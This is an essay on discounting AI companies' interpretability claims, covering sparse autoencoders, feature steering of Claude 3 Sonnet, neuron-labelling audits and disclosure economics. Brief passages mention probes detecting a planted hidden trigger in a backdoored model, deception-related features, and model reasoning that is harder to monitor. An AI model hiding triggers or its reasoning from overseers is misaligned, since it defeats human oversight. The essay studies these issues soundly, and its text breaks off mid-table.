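# How far to discount AI companies' claims of progress in interpretability

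## What AI companies claim about interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that a training process adjusts until the network predicts text well. Developers design that process, but they do not write the computation it produces and cannot simply read it off the parameters. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to identify the steps of that computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

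Much of the best-known interpretability work comes from AI companies, and it often concerns models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. When a company reports finding a concept such as deception or a famous bridge inside its model, outsiders have to decide how much that should change their estimate of the field's progress. They have reason to be cautious, because the company chose what to show and benefits from good news. But companies have also published failures, and outsiders have replicated some of their findings, so readers can be too cautious.

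### The basic terms, with a bridge as the example

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number in that list. An obvious first step in interpreting a model is to look for what each neuron responds to, but researchers have often found that a neuron responds to several things with no apparent connection. They call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this as a hypothesis for large language models and cite work in which polysemantic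 neurons arose even though the network had enough dimensions for its concepts.

If concepts do not sit on single neurons, they may sit on directions, that is, on fixed patterns across many neurons at once. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that appears to stand for one concept. The best-known tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum:

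x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each f(x) is a number, zero or larger, for how active that feature is on the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the gap between x and the sum and the total feature activation. The second penalty drives most of the f values to zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. A person or another language model labels each feature later by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

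In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. One feature seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were essentially all on mentions of the bridge, and its weaker ones also on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained on text alone. They then used feature steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs. When they fixed the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

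Reading showed that the bridge is almost always in the text when the feature is strongly active, and raising the feature's activation can change what the model writes. Neither test establishes that the feature is active *whenever* the bridge comes up, which Templeton and colleagues acknowledged they had more trouble measuring rigorously.

A linear probe starts with a concept that the researcher has already chosen. To build one for the bridge, a researcher would collect texts that mention it and texts that do not, record the model's activations on both, and train a simple classifier (essentially a weighted sum with a cut-off) to tell them apart. If the probe works on new texts, the information is present in the activations, but the model does not necessarily use it. As Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may ignore the information, or the probe may have picked up something that tends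 to appear with the concept, such as mentions of San Francisco. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much better the real one does. A probe used as an alarm, though, may only need the information to be present. The survey describes an experiment on a model with a planted hidden trigger, in which simple probes separated inputs with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly.

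The most demanding of these ideas is the circuit, a map of the route a computation takes through a model. Its nodes are features or other components, and its edges show how information flows between them. If someone asks which city the Golden Gate Bridge is in, for example, the route might run from a bridge feature to a San Francisco feature and then to the answer. Researchers test a circuit by disabling the route to see whether the answer fails, and by disabling everything else to see whether the answer survives. Few circuits are compact and pass both tests. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour. They also warn that an intervention that changes behaviour is much weaker evidence than a correct account of the mechanism behind it. For example, researchers can make Claude talk as if it were a bridge without learning how it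 answers questions about bridges.

### Four claims that travel together

Announcements in this field tend to mix four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

An existence claim is a claim that a particular model contains some phenomenon, such as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. A few chosen examples and an intervention can be enough to support it, because the claim concerns a single case and it matters little that the researchers picked that case. But little follows from an existence claim alone. Templeton and colleagues also found features related to lying and deception, and cautioned against reading much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

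A method claim holds that a technique finds such things reliably. Chosen examples are close to worthless as evidence for this kind of claim, which should be judged by a success rate, misses included, over cases that nobody hand-picked. The Claude 3 Sonnet work has a good small example. The model could list every London borough when asked, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60 percent of them. Figures like that are less common than they should be. Barez and colleagues list carefully selected examples, presented without failure cases or coverage statistics, among the field's persistent faults.

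A usefulness claim holds that a method helps with a practical task and beats a baseline, meaning a simpler or established method for the same job. Methods with impressive demonstrations often struggle with this comparison. Steering can change a model's behaviour, but so can a sentence of instructions in the prompt, and the survey reports that prompting often outperforms methods that reach inside the model. The question is still unsettled, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) is subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". Whichever side is right about a given task, a demonstration without a comparison to a baseline doesn't support a usefulness claim.

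An outlook claim holds that interpretability as a whole is on course to succeed. Judging it requires knowing what would count as success, and the leading teams have changed their goals. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the field had "considerable distance to cover" on most of its goals. That December, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term programme of fully understanding neural networks towards work likely to help safety at once or within 6 to 18 months. He mostly cites a greater need for such work, because there is more misbehaviour to investigate and models can solve more problems without writing their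 reasoning down. Those reasons are compatible with optimism about the tools. But progress towards complete understanding is different from progress towards catching misbehaviour, and an outlook claim that does not specify which it means is very hard to check.

All four kinds of claim can appear in a single blog post. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presents a small set of internal patterns with a special role in Claude, a technique for reading them, examples of its use in safety testing, and the expectation that understanding of such models will become clearer. There is nothing wrong with combining these claims, but evidence that the patterns have a special role doesn't by itself support the expectation of further progress.

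### How a finding about neurons became news about the field

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, published an essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Its central claim is that most neurons in modern language models have one main job, and that the field misread the early evidence for polysemantic neurons. One famous neuron in an image model was active for both animal faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

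In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he managed to interpret 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that his estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, is near 90 percent of "neuron poles" (apparently the two directions, up and down, in which a neuron's activation can move).

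Within days, readers had turned this into a claim about the field's prospects. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, collected reactions ranging from "mechanistic interpretability is solvable" to "all but solved", and an OpenAI employee wrote that the essay might go down as a major moment in scientific history. Cammarata had encouraged this by writing that the outlook for the field may be far better than he had feared, although he called the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary, with a technical paper still to come. Hyperdimensional, in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, imagined near-perfect "brain scans" of models in use, while granting that he might be wrong and that the field is very far from finished.

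The evidence does not show that interpretability is nearly solved. Thezvi pointed out that the jump from 1.7 to 90 percent was not like for like. The two figures come from different models, tools and units of counting. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thought the essay's standard for a single meaning was too loose and the finding "not a significant update to the big picture", as quoted by IBTimes UK. His deeper objection was that a neuron for pointed objects could still play a part in a harmful plan when it is active together with another neuron, so a complete set of labels would not guarantee how a model behaves. Showing that interpretability is nearly solved would also require at least an account of how the neurons work together and a practical task on which that account beats a baseline. The finding that most neurons have one main job may well make both easier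 to get, but it does not provide either.

### Who does the work and who can open the models

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have or have had interpretability teams. Goodfire is the most prominent of the start-ups. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports talks between Goodfire and OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership. Universities, non-profit groups such as EleutherAI and independent researchers make up the rest of the field. People often collaborate across these groups or move between them. The 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, MIT and Harvard, and the 2026 survey lists one author as affiliated with both MIT and Anthropic. Cammarata went from OpenAI to Goodfire. Nanda, the outside voice in much of the Goodfire debate, works for a competitor. "Outsider"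 therefore has to mean someone outside the company that made the claim, and some outsiders are more independent than others.

AI companies publish interpretability results in several places, and the amount of checking before publication varies a lot. Anthropic's team publishes on its own site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and the company adds shorter posts for a general audience. Google DeepMind described its change of direction on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where anyone can read the comments. Many papers go to arXiv, which hosts papers without peer review, and some later pass review at a conference or journal. Barez and colleagues mark this distinction by colouring representative citations according to whether the work was formally published. Publishing on a company's own site does not make a result wrong, and a company can add its own checks. For the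 July 2026 post, Anthropic invited outside commentaries, including one in which Nanda repeated some of the findings on another model.

At the end of 2026, Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini are proprietary models. Only the developer holds each model's parameters, so only its staff and anyone it chooses to let in can look at the activations. Customers and rival companies send text and get text back. For example, Lindsey relies on OpenAI's own report when he notes that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

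Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model, such as Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3.1, and inspect every activation. Researchers have already published trained SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A company can also release a method without the model it was developed on. Anthropic published code with its July 2026 post, along with a public demonstration that runs on open-weight models, so outsiders can test the method, though on a different network. Once Cammarata's technical paper gives the procedure, a university group could rerun his audit on the same Qwen model he used, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the work on the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet without the company's permission.

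## What it means to discount a reported result

An outsider who can't repeat an experiment has to judge it from the published report. How far the report should move them depends partly on what the company would have published if its claim were false. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. In terms of odds it reads:

odds after the report = odds before the report × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

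A report's worth is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. An outsider who starts at odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 percent) and sees a report worth 10 ends at odds of 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. A report worth 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The economist Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), calls such a signal neutral because it is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

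"The report" in this formula means the company's publication of this result, together with whatever it disclosed about how it got there. Readers easily confuse this with the experiment having gone well, which can have a very different probability. A discount corrects for that confusion by reducing how far the report changes a reader's belief, to account for how the result came to be published.

Dismissing a report, unlike discounting it, means treating it as worth 1 whatever it contains. Milgrom describes a market in which the buyer has decided to ignore everything the salesman reports, so the salesman reports nothing informative. Neither has a reason to change, but Milgrom thinks it is unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore even very precise information.

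Readers can discount a reported result without accusing anyone of dishonesty. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), sellers never lie and choose only how much of the truth to tell. A research team that puts its clearest example in a blog post is doing what writers normally do, and readers would complain if the team picked an example at random.

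### One demonstration, or the best of fifty

Suppose a company claims that a method works generally and shows one impressive demonstration. If the claim is true, each attempted demonstration has a 0.5 probability of being impressive. If it is false, the probability is 0.05, since an attempt can still look impressive because of luck or an easy case.

Suppose an attempt has a 0.5 probability of producing an impressive result if the method works and 0.05 if it doesn't. If the company chose the demonstration in advance and would have published it however it came out, an impressive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. If the team instead made 50 attempts and showed the best one, the demonstration could be identical, but outsiders would see something impressive as long as at least one attempt succeeded. The probability of that is 1 − 0.5⁵⁰, or practically 1, if the method works, and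 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92, if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.08, and an outsider who initially gave the method a 20 percent chance of working would move to 21 percent.

| Attempts made, best one shown | Probability of an impressive report if the method works | If it does not | What the report is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
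| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

Ten attempts, which a team might make in an afternoon, are enough to cut the multiplier by three quarters. More attempts reduce it further but never below 1, so in this example selection alone never turns an impressive result into evidence against the method.

The calculation treats the attempts as independent. Fifty attempts on closely related concepts would tend to succeed or fail together, so they would weaken the reported result less than the table implies. Attempts are also hard to define, and a team that tries several features, steering strengths and prompts may not have kept count itself.

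Outsiders usually don't know how many attempts a company made, and learning the number can greatly change how strong the evidence is. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the company made one attempt or 50. An impressive demonstration then has a probability of 0.75 if the method works (halfway between 0.5 and 1) and about 0.49 if it does not, so it favors the method working by a factor of only about 1.5. If the company adds, truthfully and credibly, that this was its only attempt, the factor returns to 10.

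When a company makes many attempts, it also has to report how many succeeded. Each success multiplies the odds that the method works by 10, and each failure multiplies them by 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. If a reader sees only the best of five attempts, that success multiplies the odds by 4.3. If the company says that two of the five succeeded, the multiplier rises to about 15. If only one did, it drops to 0.77, which is mild evidence against the method.

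A full record of 50 attempts is far more informative than any single demonstration. Suppose a method works either half the time or a twentieth of the time. Twenty-five successes would settle the matter in favour of the higher rate, eleven would leave the odds nearly unchanged, and ten would favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Those last odds are a bit artificial, because ten successes in 50 fit neither rate, and a sensible reader would conclude that the method works about a fifth of the time. The London boroughs figure from the Claude 3 Sonnet work comes from a full record of attempts, so it needs much less of a discount than the examples around it.

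### Why silence is only sometimes bad news

If a good record is worth so much, a company with one gains by publishing it. Readers might then infer that a company that publishes no record has a poor one. In 1981, economists worked out the conditions under which buyers can make this inference about sellers.

In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that can hold anything from zero to 100 apples. He knows how many are in it, and buyers know that he knows. He can keep quiet or be vague, but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. If he expects buyers to reason this way, he does best to state the true number.

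Later economists call this unraveling. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2018) describes it from the top down. The seller with the best possible news discloses it so that he isn't taken for someone worse. The seller with the second-best news then has the best news of those still silent, so he discloses his too, and so on. Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, who may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. Because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, the salesman withholds nothing that matters.

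Both results depend on conditions that interpretability research often doesn't meet. The first is that buyers can check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because nobody knows what "best" means. A claim that researchers now largely understand a model has the same problem. The second condition is that buyers can tell when the seller is holding something back. Milgrom admits that this is an extreme assumption, since it amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer can't check, but leaves that case to others. An outsider who doesn't know how many attempts a company made is in roughly that position.

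In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold information whose release would do their firms no competitive harm, which unraveling doesn't explain. In the version of his model that Ben-Porath and colleagues use, the sender has evidence only with some probability, and the audience can't tell a sender who has none from one who is hiding it.

The odds formula applies to a simplified case in which a company has run a decisive comparison between its method and a baseline with probability q, and publishes a win but not a loss. If the method is better, outsiders hear nothing only when the company ran no comparison, which has probability 1 − q. If the method is no better, they always hear nothing. Silence therefore multiplies the odds in the method's favor by 1 − q. When outsiders are sure that the company ran the comparison, q is 1 and silence shows that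 the method is no better, as in the 1981 results. At q = 0.9, silence divides the odds by ten, while at q = 0.2 it reduces them by only a fifth. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, notes that whether hiding bad news succeeds depends on how likely the audience thinks it is that there was news to disclose.

How much an outsider should discount a result for a missing test depends on how likely the company is to have run it. If a company relies on a method to check its models before release, it has probably compared that method with something simpler, so its silence about the comparison is some evidence that the method did poorly. Silence about a month-old exploratory technique is very weak evidence, because the company may not have made the comparison yet.

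Companies may also have innocent reasons for silence. Writing up an experiment takes researchers' time and may help competitors. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) treats the cost of disclosure separately from doubt about whether a manager has any news. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites a finding that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants rated a little lower did, to stand out from worse ones. In the model in *Voluntary disclosure and risk sharing* (Suijs, 2001), firms disclose relatively bad news and withhold relatively good news because they use disclosure to spread risk. An AI company might withhold good news simply to keep a valuable technique to itself.

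Control over disclosure can also affect which projects people choose. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, one project always yields 4, and another yields 0 or 6 with equal chances, for an average of 3. The chooser cares only about what an observer believes the outcome to be, and may or may not get evidence of it. If the observer expects the safe project, the chooser can take the risky one, reveal a 6, and hide a 0, in which case the observer still believes the outcome is 4. The observer anticipates this, and when evidence is available no more than half the time, the only stable outcome is that the chooser takes the risky project and the observer expects 3. The worse project is chosen even though the observer isn't fooled. If a challenger can also disclose evidence and is equally likely to have it, the bias towards risk disappears. With a proprietary model, the company has nearly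 all the access, so the theory predicts a pull towards research that might produce something spectacular. This is only a prediction, and the pull would be weaker for a research team that cares about the truth of its results for its own sake.

### When selected results are better than random ones

A blog post has room for only a few examples, so even a company that wants to be open has to select. Milgrom also studied the case of a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's pieces of data. The salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. Readers of a post with four striking features could likewise assume that the features it leaves out are no more striking than the weakest of the four.

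Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) proved in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a reader can sometimes be better off seeing a selected result than a random one. They compare a reader who sees one random result with a reader who sees the best of k results and knows it is the best of k. If a single result falls below x with probability F(x), the best of k independent results does so with probability F(x)ᵏ. Which reader is better off depends on the shape of the noise, meaning the luck that separates a result from the true quality. The best of k is better for the reader when the noise is normal (bell-shaped), but worse when it is exponential, where lucky outliers are more common.

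Selecting the best of several results raises the reported result and changes how much it varies. With normal noise, the best of 50 results lies on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true quality, but it varies only about half as much as a single result. A reader who knows about the 50 attempts can subtract the 2.25 and is left with a more precise measurement than a random result would give. If the reader thinks there was only one attempt, they credit the method with 2.25 standard deviations of luck. Some examiners rely on the same effect. Di Tillio and colleagues mention the French agrégation, a competitive examination for teaching posts, in which candidates draw two subjects and speak on the one they prefer.

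This qualifies the 50-attempts example, where each result is either impressive or not. In that example, a few dozen attempts make an impressive result nearly certain whether the method is good or bad, so the best result can't distinguish the two. Numerical scores keep more information, so a company that reports its best score and the number of attempts may tell outsiders more than one that reports a single random attempt.

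I would not rely on this too heavily when reading company announcements, because the benefit depends on readers correcting properly for selection. In the theory, readers can anticipate the number of attempts even when it is hidden, because they understand the sender's incentives and costs. Outsiders rarely know what an extra attempt costs inside an AI company. The benefit also depends on the kind of selection. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if a company publishes only results that clear some bar, a higher bar leaves the reader worse off, even with normally distributed noise. Organisations seem to decide what to publish more by applying a bar like this than by picking the best of a known number of attempts.

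*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, looks at clinical-style trials run by a researcher who wants approval. When the cost of approval itself is high enough, the evaluator loses if the researcher picks subjects for whom the treatment works best or reports outcomes selectively. The counterparts in interpretability are testing a method on the concepts where it is strongest and reporting only the tests it passed. The evaluator gains, however, if the researcher manipulates only who gets the treatment, based on how subjects would have done without it.

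People don't necessarily read selected evidence as the theory prescribes. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested a version of this game in the laboratory. Participants playing the researcher behaved much as predicted, but those playing the evaluator deviated significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. A laboratory game is very different from a technical audience reading a paper, but the result is a reason not to assume that readers already correct for selection.

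### The argument, premise by premise

The case for discounting company reports has five premises:

1. A report is worth the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by that probability if the claim is false.
2. The company chooses what to publish after seeing how its experiments came out, and outsiders don't see the rest.
3. The company gains from good news, so its choices lean towards impressive results.
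4. Choosing in this way brings the two probabilities closer together.
5. Outsiders can't fully correct for the selection with what the company has told them.

It follows that outsiders should move less than they would if the company had committed to publishing the experiment in advance.

The first premise is a theorem, so only its use can be disputed. Nobody knows the true values, for a real method, of the inputs set to 0.5 and 0.05, and a calculation with invented inputs can look more precise than it is. The formula is still useful for comparisons. For example, it shows that the number of attempts can matter far more than how striking the chosen attempt was.

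The second is often true, but it varies from one result to the next, even within a paper, as the London boroughs show. University researchers also pick examples after seeing results, so their results deserve a discount for it too.

The third premise is plausible, and there is evidence from other fields that sponsorship shifts results. But companies also lose credibility when others find that a showcased result doesn't hold up, and some have published their own failures. The argument still works with a weak version of this premise, because even a team with no commercial motive would prefer to show its clearest example. Commercial motives add a reason to suspect that this selection is stronger, or that it extends to which projects get written up.

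The fourth premise depends most on the kind of claim. It holds for the method claim in the 50-attempts example, but it can fail for graded scores. For existence claims, it may be true but hardly matter. Suppose Claude 3 Sonnet had no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and each attempt to find one still had a one-in-10,000 chance of producing equally convincing evidence. Fifty attempts would raise that chance to about one in 200. If a report is nearly certain when the feature exists, it would then be about 200 times as likely with the feature as without it, enough to move a sceptic from 20 percent confidence that the feature exists to 98 percent. But an SAE with 34 million features offers many chances for coincidence, so the one-in-10,000 figure has to allow for the whole search. Fresh tests on the chosen feature help keep that figure low.

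A company can do most about the fifth premise. It can publish its success rate, state the number of attempts, commit to a test before running it, or release its tools so that outsiders can choose their own examples. Each of these steps reduces the justified discount. Readers can also discount too much. If the company made only one attempt, a reader who assumes 50 disregards nearly all of a report that was worth 10.

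The premises therefore support a discount that varies with the claim and with what the company disclosed, rather than a flat percentage off everything a company publishes.

### The charge of judging a claim by its source

One objection to discounting is that it commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Anthropic's commercial interests don't affect whether Claude 3 Sonnet has a bridge feature. On this view, outsiders should examine the evidence and ignore who published it.

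A company's motives don't change whether a reported result is true, but they can change how strongly a selected demonstration supports it. A reader can check every step of a mathematical proof, so the writer's motives don't matter. But what a selected demonstration shows depends partly on how someone selected it, and the reader can't learn that from the demonstration alone. In Milgrom's model, a rational buyer therefore takes the salesman's motives into account by considering what this salesman would have said if the product were worse. The buyer doesn't conclude anything about the product just because a salesman is describing it.

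The same reasoning applies to every source. If a university group reports the best of 50 attempts without mentioning the other 49, its report has a likelihood ratio of 1.08, while a company's report of passing a single test it committed to in advance has a ratio of 10. In these examples, ownership matters only when the reader doesn't know the procedure, because it is then a clue to how much selection took place.

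Some readers do commit the fallacy. A reader who concludes that a method fails *because* a company praised it infers more than selection can justify. So does a reader who sees the full record of attempts, corrects for it, and then discounts the result further because its authors work at an AI company. That further discount could still be justified, for example by doubt about whether the record is accurate or the test was fair, but the reader should be able to state the reason and say which of the two probabilities it changes.

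## Showcase demonstrations such as feature steering

In their May 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues disclosed a good deal about how they chose their examples, so a reader can discount each result separately. They hand-picked most of the features they described, including the well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature, and ran a few checks on random samples.

### How the team found and checked its features

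Anthropic's previous SAE paper used a tiny, single-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. The team trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in those activations. In the largest, about 65 percent of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million live ones.

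Nobody can read through 12 million features, so the team searched for interesting ones. Usually they gave the model a prompt about some concept and noted which features were most active. Sometimes they used several prompts, kept the features active on all of them, and threw out any also active on unrelated text. They also looked at the neighbours of features they already liked, and ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's next word. These are sensible ways to search, but they only produce examples where the search succeeded.

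To check the bridge feature, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate about 1,000 of its activations by how well the text matched the label. The text matched very well where the activation was strong and less well where it was weak. The team ran this check on four features, chosen for their straightforward meanings, and warned that these were not representative.

They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each, then used it to predict when the feature or neuron would be active on new text. On average, the features scored as significantly more interpretable. Because nobody handpicked the examples, this result needs much less of a discount than the bridge demonstration, and it supports a modest claim about the method. However, Cammarata's far higher recent count of interpretable neurons suggests that the size of the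 gap may depend on how good the labelling tool is.

### Turning features up and down

An SAE reconstructs only part of a model's activations. To steer, the team set one feature in the reconstruction to a fixed value at every token, added the unexplained remainder back unchanged, and let the later layers run as usual. Interesting results typically required values higher than the feature ever reached on ordinary text. Values around 100 times the observed maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever, so the team mostly worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum.

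Some of the results were striking. When the team raised a feature for coding errors while the model read correct code, the model invented an error message. When they lowered it on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. Raising a feature for unsafe code to five times its maximum led the model to write a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. The team also asked the model to forget a word. It can't do this, but it normally replies that it has. When they set a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum, the model replied with the word and an explanation that it couldn't forget.

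Later that week the company put a steered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending $10 on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge. The blogger Simon Willison saved one of its recipes, which called for melting chocolate chips in seawater and pouring the mixture over the bridge. The demonstration carried a warning not to expect reasonable answers.

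Anthropic called steering Claude with the Golden Gate Bridge feature "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and contrasted it with asking a model to play a part. That fairly describes the intervention, which fixes one feature and leaves the rest of the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction alone. It doesn't describe the effect, because the steering changed nearly everything the model wrote, to the point that it brought up the bridge even in recipes.

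### What a steering example establishes

Steering shows that a feature has a causal effect on the output. The team ran the same model on the same prompt with and without changing the feature's activation, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from that change. Reading the texts that activate a feature cannot show this. The conclusion is only that such an effect exists, so choosing the most striking examples hardly weakens it.

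Steering demonstrations are easy to overinterpret. A feature that makes the model talk about bridges may have other effects, and a few chosen conversations are a poor way to find them. Steering may also damage abilities that the demonstration doesn't test. And a feature set to ten times its normal maximum may affect the model differently than it does in ordinary use.

Switching features off at their natural strength comes closer to answering that last question. Templeton and colleagues did this with a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that mattered most to the answer, Sacramento, concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, roughly the steps a person would reason through. The team called the example "somewhat cherry-picked" and added that for some other prompts they found mainly features tied to the input or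 the output, with no interesting steps between. They didn't say how many, so readers can't tell whether the method fails rarely or most of the time.

A steering example also doesn't show that another method would do worse. In seven cases, the team compared the SAE feature with a steering direction made by subtracting the model's average activations on one or two texts without the concept from those on one or two texts with it. Both methods worked in two cases, and only the SAE feature worked in the other five. But the team had chosen all seven from cases where feature steering had already succeeded, so the simpler method could at best tie. They also conceded that it might do as well or better with more examples. AxBench, a later benchmark, found SAEs among the least effective ways to steer.

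### Anthropic's own test of steering

Five months later, Anthropic published the kind of measurement that the showcase had lacked. For *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. They gave the model the same multiple-choice tests at each of nine steering strengths between −20 and 20. Two tests measured general and medical knowledge, another measured nine kinds of social bias, and a set of opinion questions covered abortion and immigration.

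Steering any of the 29 features between −5 and 5 did relatively little harm to the model's knowledge scores. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable. The post refers readers to the May paper for details of the technique. If the two use the same scale, the bridge example, at 10, is well outside the −5 to 5 range.

Within the safe range, steering often worked as the feature labels suggested. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percent. But it also raised anti-immigration answers by about 22 percent, while the feature specifically about immigration moved them by only about 4 percent.

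The most instructive case is a feature for awareness of gender bias, because it had been a showcase example in May. When the team turned it up while the model completed a sentence about a nurse, the model switched to female pronouns and remarked that nursing has historically been a female profession. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) lists the feature under the same identification number and uses the same sentence. On the bias test, moving the feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent, even though the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age bias. A reader could not have guessed the effect on age bias from the May example, since the label describes the texts that activate the feature and not the effects of turning it up.

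Two features, one for neutrality and one for balancing several perspectives, tended to lower bias on all nine measures. At a steering strength of 5, the perspectives feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3 percent and age bias by 17 percent without making the model less accurate on the bias test. These two were the best of 29, but readers can allow for that selection because Anthropic reported how many it tested. In a preliminary comparison, written instructions in the prompt had effects about as strong and as well targeted as steering. Anthropic concluded that feature steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and noted that it had tested only 29 of millions of features.

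Research on other models gives similar reasons for caution. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that SAE steering lowered the general benchmark scores of Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, and notes that this agrees with Anthropic's test. *Mind the coherence gap* compares a steering tool from Goodfire with ordinary prompting and describes serious trouble keeping the steered text coherent. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against stereotypes worked as intended on models fresh from their initial training, but it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs on models with further training, which are closer to what companies sell. Goyal and Daumé write that tests of whether steering changes only the intended property remain limited.

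Readers were right to discount the word "surgical" in May, but Anthropic did disclose the side effects.

### Ten predictions made before the paper

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before the Claude 3 Sonnet paper appeared, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. He reviewed them in a LessWrong post, *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024), on the day the paper came out. The Manifold question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces all ten, and the table restates them in plainer words.

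| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People look at what activates features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| 2. Researchers pick features that seem interpretable and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
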